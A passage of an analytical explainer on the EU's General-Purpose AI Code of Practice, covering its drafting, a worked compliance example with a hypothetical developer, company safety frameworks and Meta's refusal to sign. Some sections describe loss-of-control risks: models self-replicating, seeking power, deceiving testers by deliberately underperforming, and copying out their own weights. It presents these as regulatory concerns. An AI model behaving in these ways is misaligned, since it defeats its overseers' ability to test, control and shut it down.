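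These are the provisions most reasonably connected with Bengio, but he shared the work on them with two vice-chairs, and all 13 experts signed the drafts without indicating who had written what. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits the safety chapter to Bengio, Schaake and Samwald together with their six vice-chairs, and anyone outside the group can't be much more precise than that.

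### From six systemic risks to four

Working Group 2, under Samwald, drew up the list of risks that every signatory has to assess. In November 2024 the list had six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

The December list had five risks. The chairs renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and made automated AI research an example of it. They kept illegal discrimination but specified that it did not cover deliberate misuse of a model. They also added a second list, which signatories had to consider when looking for further risks. It included sexual images of children and invasions of privacy. This slightly strengthened the treatment of privacy, which the November draft had said signatories "may" consider.

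The chairs also published the criteria behind the main list. These included whether the harm could spread faster than people could respond, whether it would be irreversible, whether a developer could assess it by studying the model, and whether major international documents recognised the risk. One of the four documents they gave as examples was the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, so a report he had overseen counted as evidence that a risk belonged on the list. The other three came from the G7, the United Nations and the OECD.

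In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said the list of systemic risks might fit better in its own guidelines, because every provider has to understand "systemic risk" in the same way, including those that don't sign the code. The list stayed in the code, but discrimination was no longer among the risks that every signatory must assess. The four they must assess are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which went back to its earlier name.

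### Who should test a model before release?

Parliament had wanted independent experts to test every foundation model, but the final Act doesn't generally require this. Schaake's Working Group 4 revived part of the idea. Under the code's first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing", for instance by the AI Office or other outside evaluators, before releasing a model with systemic risk.

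The chairs cut this back in December. A developer would need outside assessors for a given risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself, or if it couldn't show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market. If it looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

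Developers had complained that there were too few qualified assessors and that the rule might become a system of official approval before release. Other participants insisted on compulsory outside testing. The chairs presented their text as an answer to both groups. They pointed out that the report was due only when the model came out, so nobody could use it to delay a release.

The weakness of the compromise is that the developer first judges whether its model is more dangerous than competing models, which is partly what outside evaluators would be there to find out. A company whose own tests missed a new ability could conclude in good faith that it didn't need outside evaluation. interface, a European think tank on technology policy, proposed instead that every developer should need outside assessment unless a four-week search found nobody qualified. It argued that this would also give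 new evaluation firms the certainty they needed to enter the market, which partly answers the developers' complaint about a shortage of evaluators. The final chapter keeps outside evaluation, but with exceptions.

### How the drafts dealt with open weights

The chairs had to write one set of safety measures for both developers who can withdraw a model and developers who can't. In the first draft, they admitted they didn't know how to do this in every case. They asked participants how the developer of an open-weight model could monitor it after release without serious side effects for its users, and what the developer should do after a serious incident.

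The chairs did settle some points about open models. The measures to protect a model's weights from theft would end with an open release, because anyone could then download them. Under the first draft, developers were expected to say when they would withdraw or delete a model that turned out to be too dangerous. In the second, the chairs limited this to models that were "not openly released". They also accepted an open-source release as one way to give outside researchers access. A developer of a closed model would have to arrange that access and promise not to punish researchers who followed its rules.

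These changes removed duties that an open developer couldn't carry out or didn't need, but they didn't raise the level of risk it could accept. The developer would therefore have to be confident about a model before releasing it, since it could do little afterwards. The chairs also suggested releasing models in stages, for example with a closed release before any open one. This was optional, but it treats open release as the last step of a cautious process. LeCun regards openness as a way to make models safer, because many more people can find their faults.

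The chairs also moved slightly towards LeCun's position on research. The first draft would have required a company to notify the AI Office before starting any training run that would cross the compute threshold. The second draft exempted a company that had strong reason to believe it would not put the model on the EU market.

### Did the chairs lean towards catastrophic risks?

Some people suspected the safety chairs of caring more about disasters than about everyday harms, and the chairs' backgrounds give this suspicion some support. Bengio's fears of disaster were well known. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that Rajkumar co-founded the British government's AI safety institute and that Zacherl joined it very early. Anderljung came from GovAI, which studies the governance of advanced AI. But Schaake had spent many years in technology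 policy more generally, and the AI Office had chosen all of them.

Hugging Face made a similar complaint about the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in *EU AI Act* (2025). It praised the chairs' work and called some updates promising, but objected that the draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency requirements. It thought this was bad for smaller organisations.

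One reply is that the chairs were following the law. The Act's recitals already mention weapons and problems of control, so leaving them out would have been a bigger departure than including them. The chairs did go further in one respect. From the second draft on, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, especially for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and accept that they should take trends in AI research into account. Anyone who shares LeCun's view that superintelligent AI is far off will think this invites speculation. Bengio has always argued that waiting for full evidence could mean acting too late. The principle itself comes from the EU treaties, which the chairs cited.

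The complaint that the chairs weakened protection for people's rights is stronger, at least for discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. The chairs themselves had explained in December that a model's developer matters here because businesses build many products on the same model, so an illegal bias in it can spread to all of them.

I think there is a fair legal reason, though, to treat discrimination differently from help with biological weapons. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, outdated model can be just as discriminatory as a new one. The Act also has separate rules for uses such as recruitment, where this kind of harm usually occurs. Those rules would be more reassuring if they were in force, but Parliament and the Council have postponed them until at least December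 2027.

### Did large companies have privileged access?

Model developers could talk to the chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies the separate workshops by calling the developers the main addressees of the code. The European Commission (2024) had promised safeguards, such as giving the minutes to everyone in the plenary. The chairs also met with member states and members of the European Parliament.

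A campaign group can learn from minutes what a company asked for, but it doesn't get the same chance to answer the chairs' questions or correct a misleading claim on the spot. The developers therefore had better access, which the Commission never really denied. The Commission had a practical reason for giving it to them, since only the developers knew in detail how they tested and protected their models.

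The leading companies also had leverage that didn't depend on the workshops, because the code would achieve little if they refused to sign it, as everyone involved knew. The AI Office planned to let developers say at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the code.

This influence is clearest in the drafts' provisions on outside evaluation, where the chairs cited developers' worries when they narrowed the requirement. They were less accommodating on security, where they made the requirements more demanding over the same weeks. In the third draft they also dropped the performance indicators they had attached to many provisions, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. It is hard to say whom that helped, because one indicator had only required developers to aim for written procedures covering 100% of their commitments, and a company could have reached that target with useless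 procedures.

The companies asked for lighter duties on outside evaluation. If they had captured the process in the way LeCun describes, they would probably have asked for heavy duties that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Meta also had access to the process, but it was dissatisfied with the code and refused to sign.

### What the chairs could only recommend

On the day the code came out, the nine safety chairs and vice-chairs published a joint statement, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces above the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but said they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Most of the statement is about things they had no power to decide.

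They wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because they thought current law left gaps. They were especially blunt about staff, writing that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and that the Commission should recruit as the British institute does, by approaching leading researchers directly, paying them much more than usual and hiring them quickly. They complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the latest developments in AI and considering what they meant for its work. This matters for Bengio's side of the argument because binding duties on developers achieve little if the regulator can't judge the quality of a safety report.

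They also asked the Commission to address the compute threshold. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but according to estimates, hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest a model's classification, or considering criteria other than compute.

Bengio defended the threshold in 2023, when he signed letters promising that the rules would cover fewer than 20 entities. Less than two years later, he and eight colleagues warned that the same threshold might soon cover far too many models. That brought him closer to LeCun's complaint that such thresholds are arbitrary, but LeCun wanted no rules of this kind, while Bengio wanted them to keep applying to the most advanced models.

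## What does the code's safety and security chapter ask developers to do?

The safety and security chapter requires developers that follow it to manage their models' risks step by step, but largely lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Its ten commitments broadly require a company to test its model for certain dangers, compare the results with limits it set beforehand, and go ahead only if the model stays within them. The company sends its reasoning to the AI Office, which can question it, but the company doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

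Suppose a company called Halden has signed the code. It is training a large language model that will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and it wants to sell access to the model online. It may publish the weights later.

### The framework comes first

Under the text published by the European Commission, Halden must write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model will cross the threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A company that knows the size of its training run in advance may therefore have to settle its safety policy before training ends.

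The framework gives Halden's limits for each risk and describes roughly what safeguards it would need at each level and who is responsible for what. Halden must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The forecast can be as loose as a range of dates, but it gives the AI Office some warning.

Halden gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of adopting it. During training, it runs quick tests at points it has chosen, such as each doubling of compute, and investigates further if the results are worrying. It does the full assessment before releasing the model. After release, it reviews the framework at least once a year, and it explains every revision in a changelog.

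### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Halden has to assess four risks, whatever it thinks of them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it significantly easier to carry out an attack with such materials, or makes the attack worse. Accidents count too.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
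- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The definition of loss of control would cover a model that its operators couldn't reliably shut down, even if it were less capable than a person at most things. It doesn't mention superintelligence or catastrophe. The chairs listed several possible causes, including self-replication, power-seeking and deception, which they said includes deliberately performing badly when the model notices it is being tested. A developer who shares LeCun's view of today's models may conclude that the risk is tiny, but must look for it first.

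The code's definition of manipulation covers only the targeting of large populations or powerful officials, so it leaves out a chatbot that encourages one unhappy user to harm himself. Halden might still have to address that kind of harm, because it must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. Examples in the appendix include public mental health, discrimination, privacy and concentration of power. These further risks count only if they meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

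For each risk it identifies, Halden writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

### Testing for what an attacker could get out of the model

Halden then gathers evidence on each risk from incident databases, expert interviews, its own tests and other sources. Its tests must be state of the art, and some must be open-ended, with testers looking for behaviour nobody predicted.

The tests must also bring out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. A criminal who fine-tunes the model and connects it to hacking tools will get more from it than an employee typing questions into a chat window. Testers therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must guard against a model that hides what it can do. The European Commission's text gives 20 business days as a guide to how much time is enough for most risks and methods.

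Halden uses the results to model how each scenario might unfold and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a percentage, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

### When outsiders have to test the model

Independent evaluators, with no financial or managerial dependence on Halden, must also test the model for each risk. There are two exceptions.

Halden can skip outside testing for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and Halden must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause that harm. A smaller and cheaper version of a model that Halden has already assessed would often qualify.

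The reference model must normally have completed the full assessment. But a model already on the market when the code was published can also serve, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is generous to older models, which may never have been assessed to this standard. Halden also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it usually can't use a rival's closed model.

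The other exception applies when Halden can't find anyone qualified. It must start searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. That is close to the four-week search that interface, the think tank, had proposed. If the search fails, Halden must treat the missing outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether to proceed. The chairs dropped the December draft's exception for developers with enough expertise of their own.

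After release, Halden must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Halden can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four risks, Halden must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than its model has reached. Halden may use other criteria for risks outside the four. It must also explain why staying within its limits keeps the risk acceptable.

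The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the code, contains tiers that can serve as an example. Suppose Halden adopts the tiers for cyber offence and tests its model with the safeguards off. The results in the last column are invented.

| Tier | What the model can do | Halden's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match public resources, or give technical help with known methods of attack | Reached |
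| 2 | Remove bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Reached: 14 of 20 simulated attacks succeed |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal | Not reached: 0 of 20 succeed |

The model is in Tier 2. Halden's framework requires three safeguards at that level: filters on harmful requests, monitoring of accounts, and identity checks for the most sensitive functions. Halden had also decided that the safeguards must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 of testers' attempts to get past them. They fail in 3 of 1,000, so the model is within the limit.

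Halden must also leave a safety margin, because users may find better ways to get past the safeguards, and later tools may make the model more capable. If several of the Tier 3 attacks had nearly worked, Halden might have to treat the model as Tier 3. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

If testers had got past the safeguards in 5 of 100 attempts, Halden could not have released the model as planned. It would have had to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, and assess the risk again. The same rule applies to further development and internal use, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model off the market.

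Halden chose the limit of 1 in 100 itself. CSET (2025) points out that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that fixing it beforehand stops them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. That is a little too optimistic, because Halden can revise its framework, provided it gives the AI Office the new version and its reasons and the framework remains at least state-of-the-art. A limit of 1 in 2 would be hard to defend. Whether Halden could defend a smaller change, such as 1 in 20, depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads the explanation.

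### Safeguards and security

Halden chooses its own safeguards against misuse, but they must resist attempts to break them well enough for the way it plans to release the model.

The chapter is more specific about theft. Halden's protection must at least stop a criminal group with the skills of about ten experienced professionals, a budget of up to a million euros and several months for the attack. It must also guard against insiders, and the chairs counted AI models among these. One listed measure is to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that it can't copy its own weights elsewhere. Halden may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

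None of the security measures apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. A model that only equals the best downloadable one is not exempt. As open models improve, more closed models will become inferior to one of them and so become exempt.

The chairs didn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking. A cautious company would claim the exemption only if its model were weaker in every ability that matters for systemic risk. Even then, Halden would have to test the model, add safeguards against misuse and send a report to the AI Office.

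### If the company publishes the weights

Now suppose Halden wants to put the same model online for anyone to download. The model's test results don't change, but most of the safeguards Halden relied on stop working.

| Safeguard mentioned in the chapter | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Still helps, though others can train the missing knowledge back in |
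| Training the model to refuse certain requests | Users can undo it with further training |
| Filtering and monitoring what users ask and receive | Works only on Halden's own service |
| Limiting access to vetted users | No longer possible |
| Withdrawing the model | Stops downloads from Halden, but doesn't remove existing copies |
| Protecting the weights from theft | The commitment ends, because there is nothing left to steal |

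Halden had accepted the Tier 2 cyber risk because its filters and account checks worked. Without them it can't rely on the figure of 3 in 1,000, and it has to assess the model roughly as an attacker would have it, with the refusals trained away. It could well find the closed release acceptable but not the open one. The chapter doesn't forbid the open release, but Halden would need another reason to consider it safe, such as evidence that attackers could already do as much with existing tools.

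Halden can still monitor any service it runs itself, but it loses most of its direct view of how people use the model. It can search code repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of misuse, offer a reporting channel, pay people who find flaws, and support outside research. It may still learn of a harmful use of a private copy only after the damage is done.

Community testing is among the forms of monitoring suggested in the European Commission's text, which lends some support to LeCun's argument for outside scrutiny. But people who find a flaw can't make everyone else install the repaired version of the model.

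### What the AI Office receives, and when

By the time the model goes on the market, Halden must give the AI Office a Model Report. The report must contain the test results, the safeguards and their known limits, any reports from outside evaluators, and a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, including what would make that case fail. For each relevant test, Halden must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials don't have to rely on the scores.

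The AI Office can let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if it sends a shorter one straight away. If the model is among Halden's most capable, Halden must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public may see much less, because Halden has to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this condition because it limits outside scrutiny.

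Halden must also assign responsibility for these risks at every level of the company. The simplest way is to follow a model in the chapter, in which a board committee oversees risk management and the heads of research or product answer for the risks their work creates. An executive who doesn't run research or product monitors how they manage those risks, and an audit function checks whether the arrangements are adequate. The chapter gives a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than making it a separate commitment.

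### Reporting serious incidents

Halden must report harm that it reasonably suspects its model caused. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and is counted from when Halden learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
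| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a security breach, probably because a breach can spread within days, while the model's part in a death may take longer to establish. Halden must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California, like the code, varies its deadlines by severity, whereas New York's RAISE Act sets a single deadline of 72 hours. New York is therefore stricter than the code on cyber breaches and slightly more lenient on infrastructure.

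The code sets no separate deadline for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Halden may still have to update its Model Report after one.

### How much of this did companies already do?

The two main documents resemble ones that developers were already publishing before the code existed. AI Frontiers compares the framework with leading companies' existing safety policies. At least 12 companies had published or announced such policies by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* called the Model Reports "basically system cards", the reports on tests and safeguards that developers often publish with a new model. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues collected passages from more than a dozen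 companies' documents that were relevant to measures in a draft of the chapter. They warned that these passages did not indicate legal compliance.

Companies had also begun to use risk tiers, test whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and protect model weights. On these points, the chapter mostly turns existing practice into commitments. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

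CSET nevertheless judged that the chapter goes far beyond industry practice, and the best evidence for this is a study of what companies had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the policies of 12 companies. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The researchers looked for four kinds of risk, much the same as the code's. Most companies covered two to four of them, and only Google DeepMind covered all four. Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%.

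Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, which is also Bengio's main concern. They must set measurable tiers for this risk and keep models from copying their own weights. They must also tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop or oversee other models.

The rules on outside evaluation and reporting to the AI Office fit the argument Bengio and his allies made against self-regulation in 2023. The risks of cyber offence and manipulation also resemble the dangers named in their *Le Monde* op-ed. However, other drafting groups wrote the list of risks and the rules on evaluators.

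The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired, contrasts AI companies with the aviation and nuclear power industries. It notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. The code only partly addresses the lack of thresholds. It requires measurable risk tiers, but a signatory can measure what a model can do and still describe the resulting risk only as "moderate".

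### Do signatories' frameworks meet the text?

Outsiders can't check this properly, because the unredacted frameworks and reports go only to the AI Office. The published assessments also use standards that only partly match the code's.

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so much better frameworks were possible with methods that somebody in the industry already used. The researchers scored written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises, or less. (They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write one of the 12 policies, that of G42, an Emirati company.)

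The European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists seven of the 12 companies as signatories, including xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Their median score is 18%, against 16% for the other five. Meta, which refused to sign, scored 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind. These scores are weak evidence of the code's effect, because some of the policies were older than the code. They do show that signing wasn't a good guide to which companies already had strong policies.

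The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's measures with companies' own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to go ahead with a model. At OpenAI, an internal group advised on safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject its advice. xAI's policy didn't explain how the company made these decisions, and it allowed for the benefits of a release to outweigh the risks shown by a particular test. Under the code, a signatory can go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that xAI's safeguards weren't tied to its risk thresholds, whereas the code requires a signatory to describe the safeguards it would need at each risk tier.

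By mid-2026 developers' safety frameworks had become fuller. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that five large developers had published or updated theirs as the American and European deadlines approached. Some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. Mistral came last, although it had signed the code. The grades cover much more than the code does, so a failing grade doesn't prove that a company breached it.

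The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The first three have signed the code, so they are still committed to proceeding only when the risks are acceptable. But they also decide which risks are acceptable, and a company that has weakened its own pause rule may well want to weaken that standard too.

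The code requires developers to set tiers and estimate severity and probability for four risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In its public summary, OpenAI gives tiers for the first three, though it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, and lists current estimates of severity and probability only for the other three. The full version may contain more.

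OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before release. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which may be visible only in the behaviour of many accounts together. But the code requires signatories to do both monitoring and prior assessment.

OpenAI's published rules are looser than the code in two other places. They say OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, while the code requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. They also treat a six-monthly update to OpenAI's report as unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code doesn't include the word "materially", and it also counts changes in how a model tends to behave and in the tools it can use. A model that became more deceptive without becoming more capable could therefore require an update under the code but not under OpenAI's rule.

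## Why did Meta refuse to sign the code?

Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. It was partly right about scope, because a few measures require more than the articles they are meant to implement. But Google made similar complaints and signed anyway, so Meta probably had other reasons too.

### What Kaplan claimed

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code, which had come out eight days earlier. TheFly, a financial news service, carried most of the post. Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that this would throttle the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back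 European companies that wanted to build on them.

Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant, or even which chapter. He did name some of his allies, but he got some of them wrong. He wrote that 44 of Europe's largest businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, had signed a letter asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. Of those five, only Airbus and BNP appear in the list of signatories in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. The list also includes Siemens Energy, but that is a separate company from Siemens.

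The chief executives of Siemens and SAP did criticise European AI legislation in an interview that summer. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Roland Busch of Siemens had refused to sign a letter asking for a delay because he thought it didn't go far enough. Kaplan was therefore wrong about the signatures, but right that business leaders were unhappy with the legislation. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes a version of his post that mentions "over 40" businesses and names none, so he may have corrected the post.

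### Meta's warnings during the drafting

Meta had come out against signing more than five months earlier. At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, Kaplan called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it put unnecessary hurdles in the way of "Western open-source AI models", as Stieffatre (2025) reports in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*. The chairs had published only two drafts by then. Eight digital lobby groups had told the Commission in January that the code would add requirements with no basis in the Act.

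The critics had a reasonable case at that stage. In *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*, Meyer (2025) writes that the second draft went well beyond the Act's wording. For example, a company would have to say how many of a model's parameters are active when it generates an answer. That adds little, since the Act already requires providers to document the number of parameters. His other example was more demanding, since companies would have to make "reasonable efforts" to check whether datasets they got from others complied with copyright law, and a company that didn't collect the data may have no good way to find out.

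The text then moved closer to what the critics wanted. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in February that some of the tougher reporting requirements would be eased, and the chairs left the check on third-party datasets out of the final version. Kaplan's opinion hardly changed. Either the chairs' concessions mattered little to Meta, or the company had decided before it saw the final wording.

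### Do the measures go beyond the Act?

A measure can be much more detailed than the law without exceeding it. Parliament and the Council deliberately left the details to the code, so a five-day deadline where Article 55 requires action "without undue delay" is the kind of detail they asked for. Kaplan's complaint is fair only where a company could comply with the article without doing what the measure demands. The table applies that test to some of the more demanding measures.

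| Measure in the code | Article it serves | Compared with the article's words |
|---|---|---|
| Keep web crawlers off known piracy sites | 53, copyright policy | More specific |
| Obey opt-outs that websites express in machine-readable form | 53, copyright policy | More specific |
| Limit outputs that illegally copy protected works | 53, copyright policy | Arguably goes further |
| Give rightsholders a contact and a way to complain | 53, copyright policy | Goes further |
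| Assess four named risks | 55, risk assessment | More specific |
| Have independent evaluators test the model | 55, model evaluation | Goes further |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | 55, model evaluation | Goes further |
| Assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company | 55, risk mitigation | Goes further, but a recital supports it |
| Report incidents within 2 to 15 days | 55, incident reporting | More specific |
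| Protect the weights against a skilled criminal group | 55, cybersecurity | More specific |

The ban on crawling piracy sites adds little to existing EU law, which lets companies mine only works they can lawfully access. The measure on outputs is more debatable. Signatories must take proportionate technical steps to stop a model from reproducing protected works it was trained on. Article 53 singles out opt-outs, which concern training data, and doesn't mention outputs. The Commission could reply that a policy for complying with copyright law has to cover every way a developer might break it. A developer might answer that the user who prompted the model to make the copy is responsible.

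Kaplan's complaint is strongest on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model, and Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", so a company could comply with the wording of the law by doing all its own testing. The chairs required outside evaluators in most cases, which restored for signatories something that Parliament had wanted and the final Act left out.

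The measures on company governance have better support. The same recital gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how a provider can manage systemic risk. A recital can't create a duty, but this one shows that the legislators had this kind of measure in mind.

The European Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. This doesn't settle whether the code goes beyond the Act, because a code that required more than the Act does would also be adequate. In making the case for signing, Virkkunen said that stakeholders had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Meta was one of those stakeholders, but it evidently didn't think the code met its needs.

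A better answer to Kaplan is that the code is optional, as the law firm King & Spalding (2025) notes. A measure that goes further than Article 55 adds no legal duties for a company that hasn't signed. Kaplan could respond that officials will come to treat the code as the standard for everyone, and he may be right.

Several of the code's measures thus go beyond the scope of the Act, but Meta's phrase "far beyond" exaggerates for most of them. CSET judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice, but that doesn't support Meta's claim, because CSET was comparing the code with what companies already did, and some of that gap comes from the Act itself.

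### Does the code create uncertainty?

This claim is weaker, because Article 55 is much vaguer than the code. A signatory at least knows which four risks to assess, how capable a thief it must guard against and how many days it has to report a breach. It also joins a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

Signing carries some legal risk. The code contains many ambiguous phrases, such as "similarly safe or safer", and in July 2025 nobody knew how strictly the AI Office would interpret them. The office could reject a limit that a company had set in good faith. Some of a signatory's commitments also go beyond its legal duties, and it doesn't get a presumption of conformity in return. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise against signing.

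Kroet notes in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the Commission published its guidelines on the same day as Kaplan's post. They reduced some of the uncertainty by addressing questions that affected Meta directly, such as which licences count as open. The quoted post doesn't mention the guidelines.

European companies were also complaining about uncertainty, but not always about the code. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French company that makes e-commerce software, gave two examples in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Nobody could define the "substantial modification" that turns the user of an AI system into its provider, he said, and regulators in 27 countries interpreted the Act differently. Both problems come from the Act and mainly concern AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models deal with the AI Office, so the second problem affects Meta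 much less in that role. (Weber also said that his company was comfortable with 90% of the Act.)

### The request for a two-year pause

The letter that Kaplan cited appeared on 3 July 2025, a week before the final code. Its signatories came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies brought together by the investment firm General Catalyst. They asked the Commission to propose a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", for both the duties on general-purpose models due to take effect that August and the rules for high-risk systems due a year later. They accepted the Act's principles but called the rules unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. They also complained about the code, which was already two months late.

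Most of the 50 names that RCR Wireless lists belong to organisations that aren't known for building general-purpose models, such as Lufthansa, the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker. Bengio's side had argued in 2023 that duties on model developers would protect the companies that build on their models. The op-ed in *Le Monde* gave aeronautics as an example, and Airbus signed the letter. The signatures are awkward for Bengio's side, but they don't show that these companies minded duties on their suppliers. The letter asked for a pause on the general-purpose and high-risk rules together, and the high-risk rules are the ones likely to cost a manufacturer money.

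The letter is better evidence for Kaplan's claim that European companies would suffer. Weber feared that they would become less competitive if American developers left Europe and took their latest models with them. He mentioned OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. European businesses clearly depend on these models. However, each developer decides for itself whether to leave, and all four except Meta later signed the code.

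Two American companies, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had also urged the Commission to postpone the Act by years, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*. Several EU governments wanted a pause too.

The Commission refused to pause the rules the day after the letter appeared. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were part of the law (Reuters, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). Virkkunen had planned to consider a delay only if the code wasn't ready, and to decide by the end of August, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The chairs delivered the code six days after Regnier spoke, so that reason for a delay no longer applied.

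The companies got part of what they wanted a year later, when Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties on model providers.

### What the other developers decided

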